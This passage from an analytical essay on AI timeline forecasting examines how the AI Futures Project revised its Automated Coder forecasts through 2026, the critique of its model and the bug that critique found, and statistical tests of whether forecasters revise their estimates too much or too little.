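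Forecasters who accept the faster pace still have to decide how long it will last. *METR Time Horizons* projected that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 because AI companies could not keep rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning once it made up a large part of their total. Kokotajlo made much the same argument in December 2025, and he thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two.

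*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* offers a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The fast trend was about two years old in April 2026, so the rule supports roughly two more years of it. In the example, the horizon would double six times in those two years. If it then went back to doubling every seven months, it would reach one work-year in November 2030, after about 55 months instead of 42. The rule is only rough, but the data alone don't justify extrapolating the fast trend all the way to the milestone.

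### The revision of April 2026

In its April update, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. (The December post had given slightly later starting points, 2030 for Kokotajlo and mid-2032 for Lifland.)

The project listed four main reasons:

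- It had switched to the new version of METR's measurements.
- It had added newly tested models, namely Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- Both forecasters had shortened their estimates of the doubling time.
- Kokotajlo had lowered the 80% horizon that he thought the Automated Coder requires, from three years to one.

These four pieces of evidence are not independent. The forecasters shortened their estimate of the doubling time partly because METR's new version showed a faster trend and partly because the new models had stayed on that trend. Most of the evidence therefore affected their dates through this estimate.

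Kokotajlo had expected benchmark trends to slow, so models that merely stayed on trend gave him a reason to move his dates earlier. In December he wrote that he would do so if the trends continued at their current pace, and in April he did.

The new requirement is harder to assess. The update attributes the reduction to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", the same model that had helped to shorten the doubling time. If Opus 4.6 did more useful work than its measured horizon suggested, then a given horizon corresponds to more useful work than Kokotajlo had thought, and he was right to lower the requirement. If it was impressive only because its horizon was long, he counted the same evidence twice.

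Nobody has much evidence about how long a time horizon is required. Kokotajlo had asked in December whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it might need to be 100 years. With the example's starting point and a four-month doubling time, the horizon reaches one month of work in July 2028 and 100 years in December 2031. The gap of three and a half years is modest given that one requirement is 1,200 times the other, but it's more than twice as large as the April revision.

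The update mentions a lower requirement only for Kokotajlo, yet Lifland's median moved at least as far. In the example, with three work-years required, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 to 4.5 months brings the date forward by 12 months. A shorter doubling time could account for much of Lifland's revision.

The project also considered evidence that did not fit the formula. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers the team respected at AI companies still expected automated research sooner than the team did. The team gave their views a little weight because, if nobody at the companies had thought the Automated Coder possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

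Kokotajlo's new date is still more than a year earlier than the October 2029 date in the first table, even though that row uses his doubling time and his requirement. The main reason is that his model does not assume steady growth.

### Doublings that get shorter

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also starts with METR's graph and a guess at the required horizon, but it measures progress in effective compute. A model's effective compute is the computing power a company would need to train an equally capable model with the methods of a fixed reference date. Effective compute rises when companies buy more chips or researchers find more efficient methods.

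Forecasters can then change how fast effective compute grows. Limits on chips, money, energy or staff would slow its growth and push the date later, while AI that speeds up AI research would have the opposite effect. Forecasters can also assume that each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before, which makes the horizon grow faster than exponentially even if nothing else changes.

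Shorter and shorter doublings have a simple formula. If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When d is 1, growth is exponential and n doublings take n × T. When d is less than 1, any number of doublings takes less than T / (1 − d) in total, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The project's median estimate of d for its new model was 0.92, so each doubling takes 8% less effective compute than the last. The next table applies this to calendar time, which is a simplification, and compares it with steady growth.

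| Example | Months with steady doublings | Months if each doubling is 8% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Three work-years, first doubling 5.5 months | 66 | 43 |
| Three work-years, first doubling 4 months | 48 | 32 |
| One work-year, first doubling 4 months | 42 | 29 |

Counted from April 2026, the dates in the right-hand column go from November 2029 to September 2028, close to Kokotajlo's move from late 2029 to mid-2028. The match is partly luck, since the example leaves out slower growth in computing power, AI's help with research, and his own adjustments. But the example shows why the final forecast dates are so much earlier than a straight line would suggest. The requirement also matters less when doublings get shorter, because the last ones are so quick. Cutting it from three work-years to one now saves under three months instead of six.

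The assumed shape of the growth curve can change a forecast more than a year of news does. In December, Kokotajlo switched his model to purely exponential growth and kept his other inputs the same, which moved its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. With exponential growth and a four-month doubling time, the forecast was 2030.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland gives two arguments for expecting the doublings to get shorter. The first is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR defines the length of a task by how long people take. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the trend must eventually speed up if such an AI is ever built. The second is that a project of many months depends heavily on planning, dividing up the work and correcting mistakes, and these skills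 carry over between long projects better than specialised knowledge does. Extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore be easier than extending it from one minute to two.

The argument from infinity supports a speed-up at some point, but not at any particular time. Lifland accepts that growth could stay nearly exponential until AI gets close to that level, although he thinks a sudden change is unlikely. His intuition was that the speed-up would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. When he compared the difficulty of different stretches by feel, he got a d of about 0.93 from hours to weeks and about 0.7 from weeks to years. In the one-work-year example, if each doubling takes four months until the horizon reaches a month of work, and each later doubling is 30% shorter than the one before, the total is about 37 months. Steady doublings would take 42 months,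 and doublings that shorten by 8% from the start would take 29.

### titotal's criticism and the reply

The team released the project's earlier model in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human coders in March 2027. That June, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing that its results depended mostly on the curve the team had assumed, and that neither theory nor data sufficiently supported that curve.

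The old model gave 45% weight to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. In one of titotal's examples, the best AI in 2025 can manage only 15-nanosecond tasks instead of 15-minute ones, and the horizon still becomes infinite on the same day.

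The team replied that anyone who lowers the present horizon should also lengthen the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI gets more capable, a far weaker AI should start with much longer doubling times, which moves the whole curve later. This answers the puzzle about nanoseconds, but it doesn't make d any easier to measure, and the date depends on d. In the one-work-year example, a d of 0.95 gives 33 months and a d of 0.90 gives 27.

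titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers and each faster than exponential. They matched the data about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The team liked this part of the critique and agreed that people can draw many different lines through the data. It considered the past data weak evidence both for and against faster-than-exponential growth, and relied on the two conceptual arguments instead. It even thought that it should have given such growth more than 45% weight. So both sides agree that the data do not determine the curve. They disagree about how much the conceptual arguments can add, and a reader who finds those arguments weak has little reason to accept dates that depend on them.

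titotal made another objection by running the model backwards. If the model describes how AI speeds up research, it should give sensible values for past years, but it implied that AI had made research slower than having no AI at all. The cause turned out to be a bug. The model assumed that AI multiplied the speed of research by about 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once it overtook the best coders. Lifland had meant the part above 1 to grow steadily in percentage terms, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code applied the growth to the whole multiplier and gave 3.06.

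Fixing this bug moved the median nine months later. The team also made other corrections, some prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, and a few it had found itself. Together, all the changes moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of the milestone by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid both critics $500 and maintained that such corrections are normal in a young field.

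The correction of more than two years came entirely from checking the calculation, and it is large compared with the revisions forecasters make after new models appear. A reader in mid-2025 could learn more about the date from an outsider's review of the code than from any model released that summer.

The two sides also disagreed about what such models are good for. titotal advised people not to base life decisions on them, declined to offer an alternative forecast, and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some estimate. Someone deciding whether to start law school, for example, implicitly assumes something about AI over the following decades. This is a good reason to make a rough forecast, but it doesn't make a detailed model more accurate than a simple guess. The team claimed only that a flawed model combined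 with judgement does better than judgement alone.

### Separating new evidence from a new model

When a team publishes a later date, readers tend to assume that AI has slowed down. The AI Futures Project's new model of December 2025 is a good counterexample. With Lifland's inputs set to their medians, the old model had given January 2027 for the superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The new model gave December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

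| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New input values, mostly for how the time horizon grows | 1 year later |
| Less speed-up from AI before it reaches the milestone | 2 years later |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year later |

About 0.6 years of the first row came from an observation, namely that the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than the old inputs implied. Nearly all of the rest came from changes to the model and its assumptions. (Compared with the old model's steady-growth version, which gave September 2028, the difference is three and a quarter years.)

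The change in the second row corrects a mistake about research. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled researchers' output, software permanently improved twice as fast. In practice, researchers find the easy improvements first, and each further gain takes more work. The old model also left out experiments. A researcher with an AI assistant may write code for ten experiments in the time she used to need for one, but if the company has only enough chips to run two of them, most of the time she saves is wasted.

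Lifland's own forecast moved less than the model's because he had already allowed for mistakes. In April 2025 he suspected that the team's two models contained errors he had not found, so he set his overall median for the superhuman coder at 2030, later than either model gave. In December he put the Automated Coder in mid-2032, again adding more than a year to the new model's output.

Anyone can separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of changing the model by running the old model on the new data and then the new model on the same data. The first change in the date comes from the evidence and the second from the model. The split depends somewhat on the order, though. In the first table above, shortening the doubling time moved the date 18 months earlier, and lowering the requirement moved it another 6. If the forecaster lowers the requirement first, that step accounts for 9 months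 and the shorter doubling time for about 16. The total is the same in either order, but because the split changes, a published breakdown is only an approximate guide to how much each step mattered.

In August 2026, the team changed its model again. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the time horizon had serious weaknesses as the basis for a forecast, because it was unclear what horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and because people disagreed strongly about how far the trend would depart from exponential growth. titotal had made similar points a year earlier. The team kept the time horizon but added two other ways to estimate the capability that the Automated Coder requires.

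It gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the team extrapolates the uplift minus 1. In the simplest version, the formula has the same form as before:

time to the Automated Coder = doubling time × log2((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The uplift in excess of 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028. The full model's somewhat higher requirement of 32 would add less than four months.

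This method extrapolates over only about four doublings instead of ten or more, and its end point is less uncertain. Its weakness is the estimate of the present value. METR had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but thought its study was biased downward because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Starting from 1.04 moves the formula's result two years later, to the spring of 2030.

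The doubling time is also uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's staff gave an uplift of 1.25 for one model and 4 for another seven months later, which implies a doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project adjusted this to 3.5 months because the second model, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. His caution seems justified because the first survey reported the median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code, while the second reported a geometric mean.

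The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The team extended this relationship to the revenue it would expect of a company that had just reached the Automated Coder milestone. It assumed that revenue was currently growing five- to sevenfold a year, slower than Anthropic's recent tenfold.

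With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and all three use the same model of computing power and research. The team acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Its members mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift values.

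As a further check, the team compares real events with *AI 2027*. In April 2026, it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August it estimated 70–90%. Between the two estimates, it dropped some old predictions from the comparison and changed how it scored others, so readers can't attribute the whole increase to faster progress.

The medians from April 2025 to August 2026 were as follows:

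| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Brendan Halstead, who published his first forecast in August, gave a median of January 2029. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030. He thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

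Lifland and colleagues described the August timelines as only slightly shorter. Both medians had moved about half a year earlier, a small change compared with the previous two revisions. But for Kokotajlo, half a year was a large part of the time remaining. His median was a little over two years away in April and 15 months away in August.

Some of that half-year may come from a changed assumption rather than new evidence. In August the team decided that all its forecasts would assume AI progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some of the forecasters had been ignoring them. Anyone who had been allowing for delays would now give an earlier date without having learned anything about AI. The team also replaced an approximation that would have made the model's dates too early, which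 moved them later. The small overall change may therefore be the net result of larger changes that partly offset each other.

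## How quickly to move, and tests for moving too little or too much

Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved later once and then earlier twice in sixteen months. This could mean that he changes his mind too easily, or that he should have anticipated the last two revisions. There is no outcome yet to judge him by, but readers can still check whether a series of forecasts moves the way a consistent forecaster's would.

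### Revisions should average out to nothing

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 25% chance but expects that in a year, after seeing the next few models, she will on average give it 35%. Her forecast should already be 35%, because whatever makes her expect to be persuaded is evidence she has now. A consistent forecaster therefore expects no change, on average, in her probability for a fixed event, which mathematicians call the martingale property.

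The property follows from the ordinary way of splitting a probability into cases:

chance now = (chance of the news × chance of the milestone given the news) + (chance of no news × chance of the milestone given no news)

If she updates by Bayes' rule, her later forecast will be one of the two conditional probabilities on the right. Today's forecast is their weighted average.

The forecasts in the three-worlds example fit this rule. The forecaster saw an 18.5% chance that news of an autonomous research project would arrive within the year. That news would raise her forecast to 51%, and its absence would lower it to about 19%. The weighted average, 0.185 × 51% + 0.815 × 19%, is the 25% she started with.

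She can therefore predict, with 81.5% confidence, that her next revision will be downwards. She still can't lower her forecast in advance, because a rise would be more than four times as large as a fall. If the project is equally likely to appear in any month, each month without news of it lowers her forecast by about half a percentage point, and news of it in any month would raise the forecast to 51%. So a forecaster can be consistent while making many small moves towards later dates and a few large moves towards earlier ones.

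### Why a median date can drift

The martingale property applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as "AI automates AI research by the start of 2037". It doesn't apply to the probability that this happens "within ten years", because that window moves forward with the calendar. It also doesn't apply to the median date, which most people quote.

Take a forecaster who gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived already. She never learns anything that changes this 10%. Her forecasts while nothing happens are:

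| Forecast made at the start of | Median date | Chance by the start of 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | mid-2033 | 65% |
| 2029 | mid-2035 | 57% |
| 2032 | mid-2038 | 41% |

She has made no mistake, even though her median is always about six and a half years away. Her probability of arrival by 2037 also falls with each year that transformative AI doesn't arrive, but over the first year a 10% chance of that probability jumping to 100% exactly balances a 90% chance of it slipping to 61%. Published medians have no such balance, because nobody publishes a median for something that has already arrived.

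How fast a median drifts later as time passes without the milestone depends on the shape of the distribution. A forecaster who is nearly sure that the milestone won't arrive before 2040 should see almost no drift in 2027. Because this drift can only push a median later, a median that moves a year earlier reflects more new information (or a bigger change of method) than one that moves a year later. Kokotajlo's two revisions in 2026 both moved the median earlier.

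Unlike a median date, an average date has the martingale property, but anyone who gives some probability to "never" has no average date. Forecasters who want others to be able to check their consistency should publish the probability of a precisely defined milestone by each of a few dates, and keep those dates the same in every update.

### Checking a record of revisions

The simplest check is to look for a run of revisions in one direction. If someone has moved her forecast earlier five times in a row, perhaps she should have made the whole move at the start. Such a run is only suggestive, because among 100 forecasters who each make five revisions, with even odds of moving either way, about three will move earlier all five times by luck. The odds are also often uneven, as in the example with the research project.

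Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe an extreme case in which a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. If three weeks remain and he has an even chance of a gaffe each week, a careful observer gives him a 12.5% chance of winning. If the weeks pass without a gaffe, she correctly raises her estimate to 25%, then 50%, then 100%, with every revision in the same direction.

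A stronger check uses outcomes. In 2015, the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko proposed seeing whether a forecaster's revisions predict her later errors. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, set out the method as a regression:

outcome − forecast = a + b × latest revision

If the forecaster used her information well, b should be zero. A positive b means she moved too little, because after she raises her forecast the outcome tends to be higher still, and a negative b means she moved too far. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a b of 1.2 for average forecasts of US inflation. When the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation exceeded the new forecast by 1.2 points on average.

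This regression needs many outcomes, and the date of automated AI research will provide at most one. A forecaster could use it on near-term quantities, for example by predicting every quarter what the longest METR time horizon will be a year later. After several years she would learn whether she reacts too slowly to news about time horizons, but not whether she converts time horizons into milestone dates correctly.

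Augenblick and Rabin's own test compares how much a forecaster's probability has moved with how much more certain she has become, so it can be used without knowing the outcome. Her total movement is the sum of (q − p)² over all her revisions, where each revision is from p to q. Her uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a consistent forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

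Because the average of q is p, the average of (q − p)² is the average of q² minus p². The fall in uncertainty, p − p² − q + q², has the same average because p and −q cancel on average.

Intuitively, a forecaster should change her mind only when she learns something, and learning should on average move her closer to 0% or 100%. Someone whose estimate swings between 30% and 70% for years is probably reacting to noise.

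At 25%, the forecaster in the example has an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which is also the total movement she should expect by the time she learns the answer. Going from 25% to 51% produces a movement of about 0.067, over a third of that total, and raises her uncertainty to 0.25. This doesn't mean she made a mistake, because the much more likely quiet year involves little movement and lowers her uncertainty to 0.155. Averaged over both cases by probability, movement and the fall in uncertainty are each about 0.015.

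Large single revisions therefore weigh heavily in this test. If she went from 25% to 51% one point at a time, the total movement would be only 0.0026.

A single record can show too much movement but never too little, because in cases like the politician's a consistent observer can become certain while hardly moving. Even too much movement is hard to show. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a consistent observer who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true cut-off is nearer 1.31. Reaching 1.31 would take 131 revisions of ten points each. Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 went from 25% to 15% and then to 26%, a total movement of only 0.022.

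The test is much more useful with many records. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 across the data. A forecast that starts at 25% produces 0.1875 on average, so reaching 3 takes about 16 such forecasts, each followed until the answer is known. The forecasts should also be reasonably independent, and forecasts of several AI milestones by the same people are not. The test works only for yes-or-no events. A series of average dates could swing by decades and still be consistent if the forecaster is uncertain enough, so a reader can't judge it without knowing the spread around each date.

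Augenblick and Rabin compared their test with simple checks for drift and for runs by simulating forecasters who made known mistakes. With 100 records, each test detected the mistake this often:

| Test | Gives evidence 85% of its proper weight | Gives evidence 120% of its proper weight | Starts at 60% when 50% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement against uncertainty | 63% | 62% | 6% |
| Each revision against the previous one | 14% | 14% | 6% |
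| Average revision different from zero | 8% | 3% | 52% |

All three tests raise a false alarm about 5% of the time, so the lowest figures in the table amount to no detection. The last column matters for AI because a forecaster who reasons well from too sceptical a starting point will keep moving her estimate earlier. The movement test would miss this, while a plain average of her revisions might detect it. This crude check for drift is therefore worth keeping, though it needs many records to be informative.

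### Who moves too far, and who not far enough

Psychologists long believed that people mostly revise their beliefs too little. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, suspected that psychologists thought so because earlier experiments had used only fairly strong evidence. The researchers told 500 people online that a computer had picked one of two decks with equal probability. One deck had a certain share of diamonds and the other had the same share of spades. Each person saw one card from the chosen deck and stated the chance that each deck had been picked. The researchers varied the strength of the evidence across 16 levels by changing the shares, and they knew the correct answer every time.

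People moved too far when the correct answer was below 60% and not far enough when it was above about 67%. The researchers put the switching point at 64%. They fitted the answers with the formula

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

where strength is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On this curve, a card that should take someone from 50% to 55% takes her to about 56.5%, and a card that should take her to 90% takes her to only 83%. The weakest cards had about twice the effect they should have had.

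A switching point of 64% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. In the three-world example, the benchmark score had a ratio of 2 between the fast and slow worlds, which is close enough to 1.8 that people would weigh it about correctly. The research project had a ratio of 12, but the curve implies that people would treat it as about 6. So if AI forecasters behave like the people in the experiment, they overreact to minor weekly results and underreact to the rare events that should change their minds.

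That condition is doubtful. The participants knew the exact contents of the decks, whereas someone forecasting AI has to guess the likelihoods. People who scored better on a short reasoning test made smaller errors in both directions, and practice also helped. But forecasters get very little practice with long-range questions, since hardly any have resolved.

Augenblick and colleagues also looked for the same pattern where people had real money at stake. They used more than 5 million trades on over 20,000 sporting events, and over 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. They couldn't observe how strong each piece of news was, so they used the time remaining as a stand-in, because today's news usually reveals little about an index level months away and a lot about tomorrow's. Prices moved more than uncertainty fell when the game's end or the option's expiry was far off.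 In the last two weeks before expiry, option prices moved less than uncertainty fell. Option prices reflect traders' dislike of risk, so they are not pure forecasts, but the sports data showed the same broad pattern.

The closest comparison to AI forecasting is probably a set of geopolitical forecasts from 2011 to 2014, which Augenblick and Rabin analyzed with their movement test. The 3,408 volunteers forecast 291 events and updated their probabilities over time. On average, their probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests that making large revisions is partly a personal habit. Forecasts from a baseball website's algorithm moved about 7% too little.

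A group's average forecast can move too little even when its individual members move too far. Bordalo and colleagues ran the regression of errors on revisions for 22 series of US economic forecasts, including output, inflation, unemployment and interest rates. The forecasts came from two surveys of about 40 professionals or institutions each, with some series going back to 1968. For the average forecast, b was positive in 17 of the 22 series, meaning the average moved too little, but for individual forecasters it was negative in 14, meaning they moved too far. For nominal GDP, for example, b was 0.56 for the average and −0.22 for individuals.

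An invented example shows how individual forecasters can overreact while their average moves too little. Suppose growth will be 8 points higher than everyone expected, and each forecaster has a private hint of this. The hints are so noisy that each forecaster should revise by only a quarter of the change hers indicates, but she revises by three-eighths, so she overreacts by half. Averaging the forecasts cancels the noise in the hints, and the average rises by three-eighths of 8, or 3 points, which is 5 points short of the outcome. The average moves too little because each forecaster has used only her own hint.

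Bordalo and colleagues estimate that individual forecasters react about 50% more than they should, although even individuals moved too little on unemployment and short-term interest rates. Forecasters may also have reason to smooth their published numbers to protect their reputations, and careless reporting could produce a negative b by itself. To check for this, the researchers used revisions at one forecast horizon to predict errors at another, and they still found overreaction.

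The explanation applies to AI forecasts only in part. It relies on people having different information, but AI forecasters all see the same METR chart on the same day. If they all overreact to it, the crowd's median will too. Private information, such as what staff at AI companies know about unreleased models, fits the explanation better. When a crowd moves slowly after a public result, its members may be updating too slowly, may doubt the result, or may not have logged in lately, and the median alone isn't enough to tell which.

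### Carlsmith's argument about predictable updating

The most common complaint about AI forecasts is that people revise them too late. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) noticed that each impressive new model made many people much more worried about AI causing a catastrophe, including people who had expected such a model. If they had really expected it, they should have been worried already. His argument is about the probability of catastrophe, but it applies equally well to the probability that AI automates research by a given date.

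His main example concerns GPT-6, which was then years away. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". She guesses that she would put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it were and 10% if it weren't, so her overall estimate is 18%. But when she sees that the model is scary smart, her estimate jumps to 50%. If she had foreseen this reaction and trusted it, she would have said 42% from the start, since 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

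The inconsistency could cost her money. Suppose she agrees in advance to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, for $30, with the deal taking effect only if GPT-6 is scary smart. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her at that point, so the price seems good. When the time comes, she values it at $50 and has to hand it over for $30. (The example ignores the obvious trouble with collecting on such a bet.)

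Carlsmith also derives a limit on how likely a forecaster can think a large rise in her estimate is. If she is consistent, she can't give more than a 50% chance that her probability will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. If she were at 25% and thought it 60% likely that she would later reach 50%, that possibility alone would contribute 30% to her expected future probability, more than her current 25%.

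He applies the argument to himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%, which implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the AI was built. When he imagined facing such systems, he expected to be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He found the problem by splitting his forecast into parts, without having to see a new model.

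The pattern he describes may mean that the earlier forecast was too low, or that the later one is too high. A person with a fear of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once she boards, but she shouldn't raise her estimate today because of that. Carlsmith discusses this case and says he generally trusts his later self more, because that self will have seen more evidence. The card experiment gives some reason for caution, since people tend to make too much of weak evidence, and a demonstration that was already on trend is weak evidence. Forecasts should partly fall back after each wave of excitement if people are overreacting, and stay up if the earlier forecasts were too low.

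A more basic reply is that a sound forecaster can have a run of surprises in one direction, simply because of which world she is in. The martingale property averages over all the worlds she considers possible, weighted by her own probabilities. Within any one of them, her forecast does have an expected direction. In the three-world example, her average forecast at the end of the year would be:

| True world | Her initial weight on it | Her average forecast after a year |
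|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50% | 21% |
| Medium | 35% | 25% |
| Fast | 15% | 38% |
| Weighted average | | 25% |

A forecaster who had good reason to think fast AI progress unlikely will probably keep moving her estimate earlier if progress turns out to be fast. Critics will then be able to say that anyone could have seen it coming, but if progress had been slow, she would have moved her estimate later and nobody would have complained. Forecasters also react to the same events, so if a hundred of them all move earlier three times in a row, that is closer to one run of surprises than to a hundred independent ones.

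Some sizeable upward revisions are unremarkable by Carlsmith's limit on the chance of such a rise. The limit was 58% for Greenblatt's move from 15% to 26%, and 50% for Carlsmith's own doubling from 5%. Several doublings in a row are less likely, with a limit of one in eight for three of them. They would be hard to excuse if the forecaster also claimed that AI had progressed just as she expected, whereas a forecaster who was openly surprised each time has an explanation.

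Carlsmith accepts much of this. He gives an example, which he credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace, of a passenger on a boat. She thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will see a sign saying so. Most likely she will see no sign and her estimate will rise to 10%, even though she will probably survive. Someone who expects advanced AI to arrive, and expects it to turn out fine, can likewise expect to grow more worried for a while. But the rise from 8% to 10% is small, and the same reasoning doesn't justify a jump to 50%.

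He also warns against correcting an estimate slowly just to stay consistent. If the old number was wrong, the forecaster should say "oops" and go straight to the right one. Moving there in several small steps would create the predictable revisions he complains about, even if it might look more dignified.

His argument is most useful before the news arrives. A forecaster can write down what she would forecast if the next model stays on trend and what she would forecast if it doesn't, then check that the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, matches her current forecast. Greenblatt did half of this when he stated how far he would move if Anthropic's fourfold productivity gain proved real. Without a written record, outsiders can rarely tell whether a forecaster updated too late or was just unlucky.

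### Revising at once or on a schedule

The martingale property gives a forecaster no reason to delay an update. If new evidence has changed her view and she keeps her old estimate, she is reporting a number she no longer believes.

The harm from leaving a published forecast unchanged depends on how far it is from what the forecaster now believes. Under the usual squared-error scoring rule, publishing 25% while believing 51% adds 0.26², or about 0.07, to her expected penalty. A forecast half a point out of date adds 0.000025. Forecasters don't need to republish after every quiet month, but one who delays a 26-point revision until the next quarterly update to keep her schedule tidy is misleading her readers.

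Forecasters who revise only when something happens can overlook the evidence from expected events that don't happen. Suppose the forecaster in the example raises her estimate from 25% to 51% if the research project appears but forgets to lower it to 19% if it doesn't. Her average forecast after a year is then 0.185 × 51% + 0.815 × 25%, or nearly 30%. She has introduced an upward drift of almost five points a year, although each revision she made was correct. A scheduled review would make her check for what hasn't happened.

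Waiting also allows time for corrections. METR lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 within weeks, so a forecaster who revised on a fixed date in late March would have used only the corrected figure. The wide interval around the first figure was reason to give it less weight, and doing so would have brought a similar benefit without waiting. But people find this hard to do, especially on the day of a release.

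Batching the news can also lead to underreaction. When Augenblick and colleagues showed people three cards at once, people gave the evidence less weight than a single card pointing to the same correct answer. Everyone saw the single cards first, so tiredness or learning may explain some of the difference. A forecaster who reviews forty minor results each quarter may therefore dismiss evidence that, taken together, should have changed her estimate, especially if the results come from separate sources.

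It seems best for a forecaster to review small items and everything that failed to happen on a fixed date, but to revise immediately when something she had already listed as important happens. Making the list in advance keeps her from deciding, in the excitement of a release, that this one is special. The card experiment suggests that her first instinct will be to move too little on the listed items. No one has tested this arrangement on long-range AI forecasts, and so few milestones have resolved that it will be years before anyone can.

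## How forecasting crowds and expert panels have moved

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI" moved from April 2027 to August 2028. Over roughly the same period, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured rose from a little over 2 hours to at least 16 hours. The forecasters may have misread the evidence, but the question is also narrower than its title suggests.

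### Metaculus

Metaculus opened its questions on weakly general AI and the first general AI system in 2020. Most forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes expert forecasts shifting from mid-century towards the near term over five years. By early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s.

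The median forecast for weakly general AI moved later, against this trend. It was April 2027 in August 2025, October 2027 at the end of October 2025, and August 2028 on Metaculus's question list of 26 July 2026. Over the last nine of those months, the median for the first general AI system moved earlier, from June 2033 to October 2032.

Some of the delay may have occurred because a median usually moves later as time passes without the milestone arriving. In August 2025 the median for weakly general AI was April 2027, 20 months away. A forecaster who assumed a constant monthly chance of arrival would still have a median 20 months away in July 2026, which is March 2028. The median moves later faster if her distribution has a long tail. For example, if in August 2025 she put the chance that the system still hasn't arrived after t months at 20 / (20 + t), her median would also start at April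 2027 but would be February 2029 by July 2026. The crowd's median of August 2028 lies between the two.

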